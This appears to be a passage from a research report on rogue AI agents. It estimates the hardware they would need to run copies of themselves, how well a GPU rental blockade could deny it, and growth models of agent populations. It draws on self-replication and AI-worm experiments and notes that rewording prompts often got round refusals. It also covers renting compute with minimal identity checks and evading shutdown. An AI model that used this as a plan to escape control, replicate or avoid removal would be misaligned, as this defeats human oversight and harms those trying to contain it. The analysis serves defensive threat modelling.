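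Wijk made the most detailed case for the difficulty in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a page of collected forum comments. Wijk, who had worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assumed the agent already had money. It would still need to get GPUs, set them up if it wasn't renting from a cloud, and evade the people trying to shut it down. Wijk thought that in a world like 2024's, an agent that could recruit people to buy or rent for it would be nearly impossible to cut off from every GPU. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules severely, some other country could keep laxer ones, perhaps to attract AI developers.

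Wijk thought the world could still shut rogue agents out of most of the supply, and that their position would probably get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips with more care. Wijk did not expect rogue agents to hold 5% of all GPUs or to compete with a well-funded company. The worked example is consistent with this view, since its 160 H100e are less than 0.001% of the world's stock.

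The sceptic and Wijk disagreed less than it seemed, because the sceptic was mainly thinking of agents that spend a lot of money and Wijk of agents that merely survive. Wijk argued that if tests showed an AI couldn't evade an effort to shut it down, this would be strong evidence that it posed no threat as an independent agent. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, agreed but pointed out that the same AI might still do serious damage with the access its developer gave it.

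In the same discussion, Wijk wrote that GPUs were available to buy or rent from many places with "extremely minimal KYC" (know-your-customer checks). Another commenter reported renting three servers of eight H100s each the week before with no such check. These are anecdotes from 2024, when prices were falling and providers wanted customers, and they may not describe the tighter market of 2026. The renter was also a human, who had a payment history and could answer a phone call. An agent might trigger questions that an ordinary customer doesn't. Still, the three servers hold 24 H100s, which would be enough for three copies in the worked example.

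Wijk also did a rough calculation for a much bigger model, about ten terabytes in size, split across 20 servers with eight H100s each. An ordinary data-centre connection between the servers would be borderline but would probably work. An agent built on a model that size could run only one copy of itself on everything it obtains in the worked example.

### What export controls suggest about leakage

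The closest precedent for denying accelerators to a determined buyer is the American effort to keep them out of China. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Epoch AI estimates that buyers smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

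The median estimate of smuggled chips is 3.3% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. This percentage is rough because the 20 million includes chips that nobody had to smuggle, such as Huawei's. A rental blockade that leaked at the same rate would leave 16,500 H100e in the smaller pool and 165,000 in the larger. Even a leak of about 1.5%, the low estimate, would leave 7,250 in the smaller pool, which is more than a 99% blockade is supposed to leave in total. Export controls also carry legal penalties, which a voluntary agreement among cloud companies would not.

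Prices are weak evidence for the same conclusion. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*, an undated article on a hardware news site, reports that sellers in China openly offered H100s for about $23,000 to $30,000, which is below the launch price. If the report is accurate, the controls were adding little to what a Chinese buyer paid at the time.

But the smugglers' customers were firms with human staff, offices and bank accounts, so they could sign contracts, inspect deliveries and argue with a supplier who cheated them. They also had far more money than a new rogue agent is likely to have. At the H100's launch price, 660,000 H100e would cost $22 billion, although newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Once the chips were in China, American officials couldn't simply seize them. An agent has no such refuge unless a government tolerates it, and a provider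 that discovers it is renting to an agent can end the rental in minutes. An agent would therefore probably capture a much smaller share of the supply than Chinese companies did.

In other respects the agent has the easier task. It doesn't have to move hardware across a border, because it can send its weights to a machine that is already running. It also needs far less, since a single node is about 1/80,000 of the median smuggling estimate. Controls can work reasonably well at keeping a country's AI industry short of chips while still letting thousands of nodes through.

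An agent could also get computing power from smuggled chips. Their owners have already broken or evaded one set of American restrictions, and would have little reason to reveal their chips by joining a blockade. If they rented a tenth of these chips to outside customers, the median estimate implies a supply of 66,000 H100e, thirteen times the residual in the worked example. The blockade's organisers might not know that any of it existed.

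## What one running copy needs

In the worked example, the agent rents an average of 160 H100e, or 20 nodes of eight H100s. These could run well over a hundred copies of the agent or only one, depending on the size of its model. The accelerators that run a copy must hold all of the model's weights, plus working memory for its context, the text it is currently dealing with. The minimum is

accelerators = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for context) ÷ usable memory per accelerator, rounded up

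Usable memory is a little less than the listed amount, because the inference software needs some for itself. Most of the launch commands in vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from an open-source project that makes such software, let the model and its context fill about 90% of each accelerator's memory. On an 80-gigabyte H100, that is about 72 gigabytes. The formula doesn't account for speed, so a copy on the minimum hardware may be slow.

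### Lower precision and mixtures of experts

Developers have traditionally stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Anyone who has the weights can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which halves or quarters the memory they need. Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters. At 16 bits its weights take 1,350 gigabytes, more than a node of eight B200s can use. At 8 bits they take 675 gigabytes, which fits on a node of H200s but not on a node of H100s. At 4 bits they take about 340 gigabytes, which fits on a node of H100s or even A100s. This arithmetic matches the requirements in NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, which lists several nodes at 16 bits, one node of B200s or H200s at 8 bits, and one node of H100s or A100s at 4 bits.

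Rounding can make a model less accurate. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* recommends the 4-bit version because it performs about as well as the 8-bit one, but warns that performance drops when the context exceeds 64,000 tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) An agent on a long task would often exceed that limit, so it might need the larger 8-bit version.

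An agent also can't count on halving the memory again by rounding the weights, because some developers already round them before release. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes only in 4-bit form. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. Some parts of K3 still use 16 bits, according to the GPU cloud company Runpod, so the average is about 4.5 bits per parameter and the weights take 1,560 gigabytes instead of 1,400. K3 had no training to prepare it for rounding to 2 bits.

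K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, as most of the largest open-weight models now are. It divides most of its parameters into 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of these blocks for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 27 but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

### One copy, many agents

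To generate a token, an accelerator has to read the model's active weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic when there is only one request. Software can use that time by batching requests from many users or agents, reading each weight once and applying it to all of them. One loaded model can then work on dozens of separate tasks, each with its own context.

A user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 gives measurements from two nodes of eight H200s each. A single request got 16.8 tokens a second. The total rose to 77 tokens a second with 16 requests at once and 147 with 54. That is nearly nine times the single-request rate, though a typical request took 60 seconds instead of 28. The total was still rising at 54 requests, the most the user tried.

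Context memory limits how many agents one copy can serve. The weights filled about 103 of each accelerator's 141 gigabytes, and the software set aside another 8 for context, enough for about 309,000 tokens in all. Shared among 54 agents, that is 5,700 tokens each, or several pages of text. An agent working on a large programming task may need 100,000 tokens, so one copy could serve only three such agents. One configuration in vLLM's guide eases this limit by setting aside about 2,400 gigabytes of the server's ordinary memory, which is slower, to store part of the context.

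Newer hardware with well-tuned software does far better. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a peak of 12,566 tokens a second per Nvidia B300 accelerator on agents' programming work. That figure probably counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 147. Still, it suggests that a rogue agent with modern chips and good engineering could run a fairly large workforce on one copy. The workforce would also be easier to stop, since shutting down that copy would halt all of it.

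### From one GPU to four nodes

The table applies the formula to three open-weight models. The context memory figures for the first two are assumptions, and the figure for the third is the total that the H200 user measured. An H100 has 72 gigabytes of usable memory, and an H200 has 127.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Context memory | H100s needed | H200s needed | Hardware in published set-ups |
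|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB at 16 bits | 10 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 A100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 560 GB at 4.5 bits | 50 GB | 9 | 5 | 8 H200s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 127 GB | 24 | 14 | 32 H100s, 16 H200s or 8 B300s |

The smallest model can run on a gaming card instead of a data-centre chip. Compressed to 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. Epoch AI priced that card at under $2,500 in 2025. The cheapest purchase in the previous section, eight H100s, cost more than a hundred times as much.

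Open-weight models of about a trillion parameters are now common. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one release from late October. The best model of this size in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The table's hardware requirement, eight H200s at 4 bits, comes from vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. A node of H100s is almost enough, but after loading 560 gigabytes of weights it has only about 16 gigabytes left for context. The worked example assumes a model that fits comfortably on such a node, so the agent would have to run something a bit smaller, such as the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

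Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, scores 341 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, against 327 for the runner-up. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can download the model and that it can run on Huawei's accelerators. A blockade therefore can't focus only on Nvidia hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training. It is the same size as K3, so published set-ups for K3 apply to it.

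Those set-ups use more accelerators than the formula gives, because a model can be split evenly only across certain numbers of them. Hyperstack, a cloud company that ran K3 on H100s, explains that the number of accelerators had to divide both 96 and 7,168, two of the model's internal dimensions. Twenty-four doesn't divide 7,168, so Hyperstack used 32, at $64 an hour. That was a "spot" price, which is discounted because the provider can take the machines back at short notice. Yotta Labs (2026) considers it unrealistic to run K3 on a node of eight 192-gigabyte accelerators, because the weights alone would fill their combined memory of about 1,500 gigabytes.

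If all 160 H100e in the worked example were H100s, the agent could run 160 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, ten copies of a trillion-parameter model on two nodes each, or five copies of K3.1 Pro. If they were H200s, it could run twenty copies of the trillion-parameter model or ten of K3.1 Pro.

### A ten-trillion-parameter model

Most developers don't publish the sizes of their strongest closed models, but some of these may be much bigger than K3. Wijk's estimate from the 2024 LessWrong discussion, a useful starting point, assumes a model with ten trillion parameters at one byte each, or 10,000 gigabytes of weights. By the formula, the weights alone need 139 H100s. Wijk assumed 20 nodes, which have 160 H100s, leaving about 1,500 gigabytes for context.

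Wijk asked whether an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte a second could link the nodes. The nodes would form a pipeline. Each would hold a twentieth of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation for a token and send the result to the next node. The result is a list of numbers as long as the model's width, which Wijk assumed to be 32,768. At one byte per number, each token's result takes up about 32 kilobytes. The link can carry about 30,000 of these a second, which caps the output of the whole pipeline. Wijk halved the figure to 15,000, since no link is busy all the time.

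The next step was to see whether 15,000 tokens a second would make good use of the accelerators. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Wijk assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active, so each node does

2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token

Running at 15,000 tokens a second uses 3,750 trillion operations a second, or about 24% of the peak for eight H100s. Inference often reaches no higher a share of the peak even with fast links, so Wijk concludes that the connection would probably be good enough.

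The arithmetic is correct, but two of the assumptions look dated. K3's width is only 7,168. Even at two bytes per number, a model that narrow would send 14 kilobytes per token, so the link could carry about 70,000 tokens a second. But K3 uses only one parameter in 27 for each token, where Wijk assumed one in four. In a ten-trillion-parameter model this sparse, each node would do about 37 billion operations per token, so 15,000 tokens a second would use less than 4% of its peak. With K3's width as well, the figure would be about 8%. Wijk warned that the link might severely constrain much sparser models. An agent that mainly wants a working copy might not mind, though, because the hardware would be used less efficiently but total output would be no lower.

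Memory sets a tighter limit. The H200 user's set-up took about 0.4 megabytes, across all its accelerators, for each token of context. If the larger model needed the same, 1,500 gigabytes would hold about 3.7 million tokens, enough for 37 agents with 100,000 each. These agents would also be slow. Each token has to pass through all 20 nodes before the same agent's next token can start, and each node may have to read up to 500 gigabytes of weights. At an H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second, the full trip takes up to 0.37 seconds. Each agent would get between 3 and 11 tokens a second, depending on how many experts the agents' requests used. All 37 together would get at most about 400, a small fraction of what the link can carry. Even if better software fitted ten times as many agents into the same memory, the link would have room to spare. The link would slow the agents mainly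 when they read, since a 100,000-token document would take at least three seconds to cross it.

The estimate fails if the nodes are far apart. Within one data centre, handing a token from node to node adds very little delay. If each handover between countries takes 50 milliseconds, twenty of them add a second to every token, and an agent that writes 1,000 tokens before its next action would wait about 20 minutes. An agent that can find only one or two free nodes at each of a dozen providers could run many copies of a smaller model but could hardly run this one.

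It also fails if the software can't run the model as a pipeline. The usual alternative is to split every layer across all the accelerators, which needs much faster links because they have to exchange results at every layer. Lambda, a GPU cloud, ran K3 with layers split inside each node and a pipeline between two nodes, and it still listed fast specialised networking as a requirement. The H200 user tried a pipeline with vLLM's software in July 2026, but it crashed, and they got the model working by splitting the layers across both nodes instead. Such problems may not last, and a skilled agent might fix them itself.

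The agent also has to keep all 20 nodes running at once. Losing one would stop its only copy until it replaced the node, whereas with a small model it would lose only a few of its copies. At the failure rate that Nanos and colleagues assumed for a middling provider, one of the 20 would break about every four days. Expiring rentals are a bigger problem. In the worked example, the agent averages 20 nodes by holding 30 rentals, each active two-thirds of the time. If they lapse independently, it has 20 or more nodes only a little under 60% of the time.

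Lower precision would considerably reduce the number of nodes needed. At K3's average of 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 5,600 gigabytes. Ten nodes of H100s could hold them with little room for context, and five nodes of B200s would have some memory to spare. Twenty nodes is therefore a reasonable figure for H100s at 8 bits, but not a minimum for models of this size.

### The Palisade experiment

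Besides finding a machine with enough memory, the agent has to get onto it, move the weights there and set up the inference software. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested whether language models could do all of this without human help. They gave each agent a single prompt to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there. In most runs, the agent and its target were separate, isolated systems on the same GPU server. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

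The first four models in the table copied themselves. The last two run only on their developers' hardware, so they copied the largest of the Qwen models instead.

| Model in charge | Hardware for the new copy | Runs | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 A100 | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 A100 | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
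| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 H100s | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 H100s | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model with more than four times as many parameters, using half as many accelerators. It was tested in only 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. If refusals count as failures, its measured rate falls to 27%. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because its owner can train them away, and Air and colleagues found that rewording the prompt often avoided them.

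An agent that rents its machines doesn't have to break in, so the second half of the task is more relevant to it. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs, moved the weights across in 27 of them and got the copy working in 16 (57%). Nearly all the failures after it gained control came when it tried to start the inference software. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context, rather than to a lack of ability. An agent that could try again on a rented machine would probably succeed before long.

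The team also tried one chain of copies on four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, three with an A100 and one with an H100. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy made the next. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, which matters mainly for how fast a population could grow. One run can't establish a success rate, but in separate tests, with the 122-billion-parameter model attacking different targets, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

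The experiment made the search for hardware much easier than it would be in reality. The researchers gave each target enough accelerator memory, one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and they told the agent its address. Air and colleagues think that finding a vulnerable server with enough memory would probably be the main bottleneck. The experiment does show that an accelerator renting for $1 to $2 an hour can run a model capable of installing itself on another machine, though the agents were following instructions, so it doesn't show that a model would try this on its own.

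### Whether models this small matter

A reasonable objection is that a 27-billion-parameter model isn't the kind of rogue agent anyone should fear. It might survive for a while on a neglected server, but outwitting a serious attempt to remove it, or earning enough to expand, probably takes abilities closer to the frontier. As Air and colleagues point out, a frontier agent would have to steal its own weights or recreate them, and might then need much more hardware and specialised systems to run them. It would have to move perhaps several terabytes out of a well-guarded company unnoticed, or else do a training run, which takes far more computing power than inference. The 81% for Opus 4.6 doesn't refute this objection, because Opus installed a much weaker model than itself.

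The objection is sound for now, but the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The Palisade results fit this pattern. Qwen3.6-27B, running on one A100, made working copies more often than the leading closed models of mid-2025 did on the same targets. Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time and GPT-5 never did. The comparison isn't exact, because the closed models used different agent software and had to move a larger model. A cleaner comparison is between the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, which are one generation apart. Excluding runs the models refused, the rate of gaining full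 control of the target rose from 36% with the older model to 81% with the newer one.

Size is also a poor guide to ability among current models. In Artificial Analysis' ranking from late November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion parameters, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 321 with 1 trillion, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 scores 318 with 2.4 trillion. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the smallest model's weights would fit on two H100s, while the largest model's would need at least 19. An agent could use nine-tenths less hardware by choosing the smallest model over the largest, if these scores reflect the abilities an agent needs.

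Falling prices also suggest that running an equally capable model takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Cheaper chips, better batching and thinner profit margins all contribute to falling prices, so the number of accelerators needed may not have fallen as much.

The best open-weight models, however, have been growing. Kimi K2 through K2.6 had a trillion parameters each (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and fit on one node of H200s, but K3, released in July, needs two. A rogue AI would therefore need more hardware over time to stay near the frontier, even though a fixed level of ability requires less.

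Which of these trends matters more depends on what makes an agent dangerous. If an agent is dangerous only when it is more capable than the defenders' own AI, one running last year's model on a single accelerator isn't much of a threat, because the defenders will have this year's model. But if an agent needs only some fixed level of capability to support itself and avoid removal, cheap hardware will eventually be able to run one, and the defenders' better AI may not help a small GPU cloud that never checks its machines.

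An agent built on an open-weight model requires no theft but starts somewhat behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. This is slightly wider than in October 2025, so open models are keeping pace but not catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can complete.

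The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking, which matters more to a rogue agent than most abilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. At 4.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would take about 420 gigabytes, so one node of H100s could run it with room for context. If the gap stays the same, by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of late 2026, though running it may take more than one node.

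## What a growing population needs

One loaded model can work on many tasks at once, so a population of agents needs fewer nodes than it has members:

nodes = agents ÷ agents served per node

An agent here is one stream of work with its own context, such as a single programming task. A node with newer chips can serve about forty times as many agents as one with older chips, so the same population might need either a few rented machines or a large data centre.

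### From 1,000 agents to a million

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded programming sessions of up to 200 steps, adding agents until the hardware can't keep up. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, and 95% of replies must start within ten seconds. NVIDIA reports that, running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an H200 supports 1.4 agents and a GB300, a much newer chip, supports 57.5. That is 11 and 460 agents per eight accelerators. NVIDIA gives the minimum speed per agent as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20.

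Both figures need some adjustment for a rogue agent. The GB300 figure of 460 is a ninth of what a full rack of 72 linked accelerators can serve, and such a rack is probably harder to rent quietly than a single node. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, which take 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so an agent that could find only H100s would need two nodes to run one copy, or would have to use a smaller model.

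SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports tests of the same model under longer contexts, with 384 agent sessions at once on eight B300s and 196 on eight B200s. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put the median request at 88,000 tokens, about three times the average in the other benchmark. Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two chips. The B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of context and the B200s for 22 million, or roughly 112,000 tokens per session on both. The H200s had so little memory left that they could handle only a small number of sessions. SemiAnalysis chose these loads for testing, and they don't guarantee each agent a minimum speed.

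Speed matters because an operator can run more agents by running each one more slowly. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives the example of 1,000 specialised chips, each equal to 100 H100s, running a model of ten trillion parameters. They could serve 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 agents at 1,350. The slower arrangement has 440 times as many agents but produces only about 15 times as many tokens, so the number of agents can exaggerate how much work a population does. For early 2027, Dean forecast an arrangement between these two, with 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second each on 400,000 H100e, or six agents per eight H100e.

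Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives a similar range for the whole world. It estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on context length. With 20 million H100e sold by then, every eight H100e could produce 200 to 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 7 to 267 agents at 30 tokens a second each.

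The table uses three of these figures. Numbers of nodes are rounded, and a node means eight accelerators of the type shown.

| Agents | H200s (11 per node) | B200s (196 per node) | GB300s (460 per node) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 9,100 | 510 | 220 |
| 1 million | 91,000 | 5,100 | 2,200 |

A million agents would need about 727,000 H100e if they ran on H200s, which is more than the entire smaller example pool. On B200s they would need about 93,000, which is more than a 90% blockade leaves in the smaller pool but less than it leaves in the larger one. The 160 H100e the agent obtains in the worked example would be enough for about 220 agents on H200s or 1,600 on B200s.

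At the assumed rental price of $2.50 per H100e per hour, each agent would have to earn about $43 a day to pay its rent on H200s, but less than $6 on B200s. Newer chips may rent for more per H100e, because they serve more agents. The growth rates that Epoch AI reports for agent capacity and 8-bit arithmetic imply that the average H100e can serve about 1.8 times as many agents each year. A residual that stays the same size in H100e will therefore hold more agents over time, unless the providers outside the blockade keep only old chips.

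### A simple growth model

The table shows what a population needs once it reaches a given size. Whether it can reach that size depends on how fast it adds and loses nodes. The following model illustrates this with assumed rates.

Suppose the population occupies n nodes. While free nodes are plentiful, each occupied node adds r new ones a day. Defenders find and shut down a fraction d of the nodes each day, which is the removal rate. The ceiling, K, is the number of nodes the population could occupy if nobody removed any. Then the daily change in the number of nodes is

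dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K) − dn

The first term is growth. It slows as the population approaches the ceiling, because free nodes become harder to find. The second term is removal. If r is greater than d, the two terms balance when

n = K(1 − d/r)

If d is equal to r or greater, the population dies out.

A 99% blockade of the smaller pool leaves 5,000 H100e, so K is 625 nodes if the nodes use H100s. Let r be 0.1, so each node adds one more every ten days, and let d be 0.02, so a node lasts 50 days on average before defenders find it. The population then settles at 625 × (1 − 0.2) = 500 nodes. Starting from one node, it doubles about every nine days at first, reaches 250 nodes after 78 days and passes 450 after 105.

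With the same smaller pool and an r of 0.1, the population settles at the following sizes, in nodes, for other levels of coverage and removal.

| Coverage | Ceiling | 2% removed a day | 5% removed a day | 9% removed a day | 12% removed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,250 | 5,000 | 3,125 | 625 | dies out |
| 99% | 625 | 500 | 312 | 62 | dies out |
| 99.9% | 62 | 50 | 31 | 6 | dies out |

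Raising the blockade's coverage from 99% to 99.9% makes the population ten times smaller but doesn't wipe it out. Removing more than 10% of the nodes a day does, even at 90% coverage. In this version of the model, then, coverage limits the population's size, but whether it survives depends on the removal rate. These population ceilings are high estimates, because they assume that the agent can get everything the blockade leaves. If it can get only the 20 nodes of the worked example, the population settles at 16.

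The equation works with averages, so it doesn't capture the risk that a few unlucky days will wipe out a very small population. If additions and removals happen at random at these rates, a population that starts with one node and has plenty of room to grow has a d/r, or 20%, chance of dying out. With five nodes the chance is 0.2⁵, about 0.03%. Defenders who catch an agent in its first days therefore have an advantage, but it soon fades as the population grows. A low ceiling restores some of that advantage, since a population that can never exceed five nodes will eventually die out by chance. Even then, someone could start another from a stored copy of the weights.

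The growth rate depends heavily on money. A node of eight H100s costs $480 a day at the assumed price. If the agents on it earn $528 a day, they have $48 left over, a tenth of a day's rent for another node. If a provider wants one day's rent in advance, r is 0.1. If it wants a month's rent, $14,400, r is only about 0.003, less than the removal rate of 0.02, and the population dies out. If the agents only break even, as in Segerie's example, they can keep their machines but can't add any.

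### Blind and informed search

So far, coverage has affected only the ceiling. It might also slow growth, because an agent wastes time approaching providers that refuse it. The amount of time wasted depends on what the agent knows.

Suppose it searches blindly, choosing accelerators at random from the whole pool. At coverage c, only a share 1 − c of its attempts reach a provider that will serve it, so the growth rate falls from r to r(1 − c). The population dies out once this is no greater than d, which happens at

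c = 1 − d/r

With the same rates as before, the threshold is blocking 80% of the pool. Each node lasts 50 days and adds a tenth of a node a day, so without a blockade it produces five others in its lifetime. If four out of five attempts fail, it produces only one, which replaces it. If more fail, the population shrinks, even with almost a fifth of the pool still open. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for herd immunity.

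If the agent instead knows which providers are open, it goes straight to them, so r stays at 0.1 and the threshold disappears. The table shows the number of nodes at which the population settles in each case for the smaller pool.

| Coverage | Blind search | Informed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 18,750 | 25,000 |
| 70% | 6,250 | 15,000 |
| 80% | dies out | 10,000 |
| 90% | dies out | 5,000 |
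| 99% | dies out | 500 |

The 80% threshold depends entirely on the assumed rates. If each node added one more every day, the threshold would be 98%. At the original growth rate, it would be 99% if the agent hid well enough that defenders found only 0.1% of its nodes a day.

Most published models of computer worms describe worms that search blindly for targets. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the standard equation for a worm that tries internet addresses at random. The worm's early growth rate is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per unit of time, multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Protecting half the vulnerable machines therefore halves the rate. The equation has no term for removal, so protection only delays the worm. Adding a removal rate, as above,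 produces the threshold.

Blind search can still be fast. Most real worms have used it, according to *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008), and *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, recounts how the Code-Red worms of 2001 infected hundreds of thousands of machines in a very short time. The 2008 paper also gives a way to calculate how much faster a worm grows when it has information about where vulnerable machines are. It treats each attempt as two guesses, first at the part of the network where a vulnerable machine sits and then at its address within that part. With 256 equal parts, a worm that guesses at random picks the right one once in 256 attempts. Information that let it guess right once in 16 would make its growth rate 16 times as high.

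These models support the calculation for random search, but a rogue agent renting GPUs probably wouldn't search at random for long. A worm that tries random addresses has about four billion to choose from, whereas SemiAnalysis was tracking only 209 GPU clouds in November 2025. An agent that approached one company a day and remembered the answers would get through the list in seven months. Twenty nodes that shared their results would need less than two weeks. The blockade's organisers might also publish the list of members to press others to join, and the agent could then skip those companies.

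The 80% threshold also assumes that the agent's chance of finding an open provider equals the open share of computing power. If the agent picks companies at random, its chance equals the open share of companies instead. Under the earlier estimate, a blockade of the 84 rated providers covers 95% of the pool but leaves 125 of 209 companies open, so 60% of the agent's approaches would still reach a company outside the blockade. To make four out of five approaches fail, the organisers would need about 167 members. If these were the 84 rated providers and 83 equal-sized firms from the tail, they would hold about 98% of the pool. An agent that picks companies at random could therefore survive at much more than 80% coverage.

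Members of the blockade could in principle keep their membership secret and pretend to consider an agent's requests, so that it wasted time and perhaps gave itself away. This would lower r and raise d, but only until the agent learned which answers to expect, and the providers that had rented to it would still be the obvious ones to return to.

### The adaptive worm study

There is little direct evidence on how fast a population of AI agents can spread. In the most relevant experiment, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines 15 times, for seven days each (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026). The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

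Each run began with one copy of the worm and ended with copies on an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. The longest chains reached seven generations. Most of the machines had no GPU, and the copies on them relied on a model running elsewhere for their reasoning. Such a network could therefore need far fewer loaded models than it has infected machines.

In these runs the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, so Guan and colleagues tested replication onto GPU machines separately. The worm completed the whole process, including setting up the inference software and starting a new copy that used it, in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 82%. Like the Palisade experiment, this result shows that a model small enough to run on one accelerator can install itself on another.

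The worm's speed is more informative for the growth model. It took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues found that growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day whether the worm had two copies or ten, and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. Had the growth been exponential, the doubling time would have been about 30 hours and the net growth rate more than 0.5 a day, five times the r assumed above.

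This is evidence against the term rn, which assumes that twice as many nodes add twice as many new ones. If additions stayed at about three a day regardless of population size, and defenders removed 2% of the population a day, it would level off at around 165 machines even with an unlimited supply. But a network of 33 machines is too small to test that assumption conclusively, because the copies soon compete for the same few targets. The experiment also doesn't measure how long an agent would need to find, pay for and keep a rented machine.

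The experiment was also easier for the worm than the real world would be in other ways. Every machine had a weakness the worm could use, and there were no active defences, so the removal rate was zero. Guan and colleagues also note that the shared GPU pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm starting from a single GPU machine. The study therefore shows that copying can work repeatedly without human help, but it gives only a rough value for r, in favourable conditions, and no value for d.

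The worm also spreads only by hijacking machines, which a rental blockade doesn't prevent. It can grow only to the number of GPU machines it can take over and keep, and that number is the same whether 50% or 99% of providers have signed on to the blockade.

### Populations that need to be large

In the growth model, each node has the same chance of adding another whether it is alone or among thousands. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if agents do better by working together. Its model covers any way of adding agents, including stolen access and open-weight models on new hardware.

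The first case is agents that work alone. Let q be the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ the fraction of agents lost during the time an attempt takes. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, so the critical success rate is μ/κ. This is the same condition as r greater than d. A blockade that makes a share c of attempts fail multiplies q by 1 − c, which gives the blind-search threshold again.

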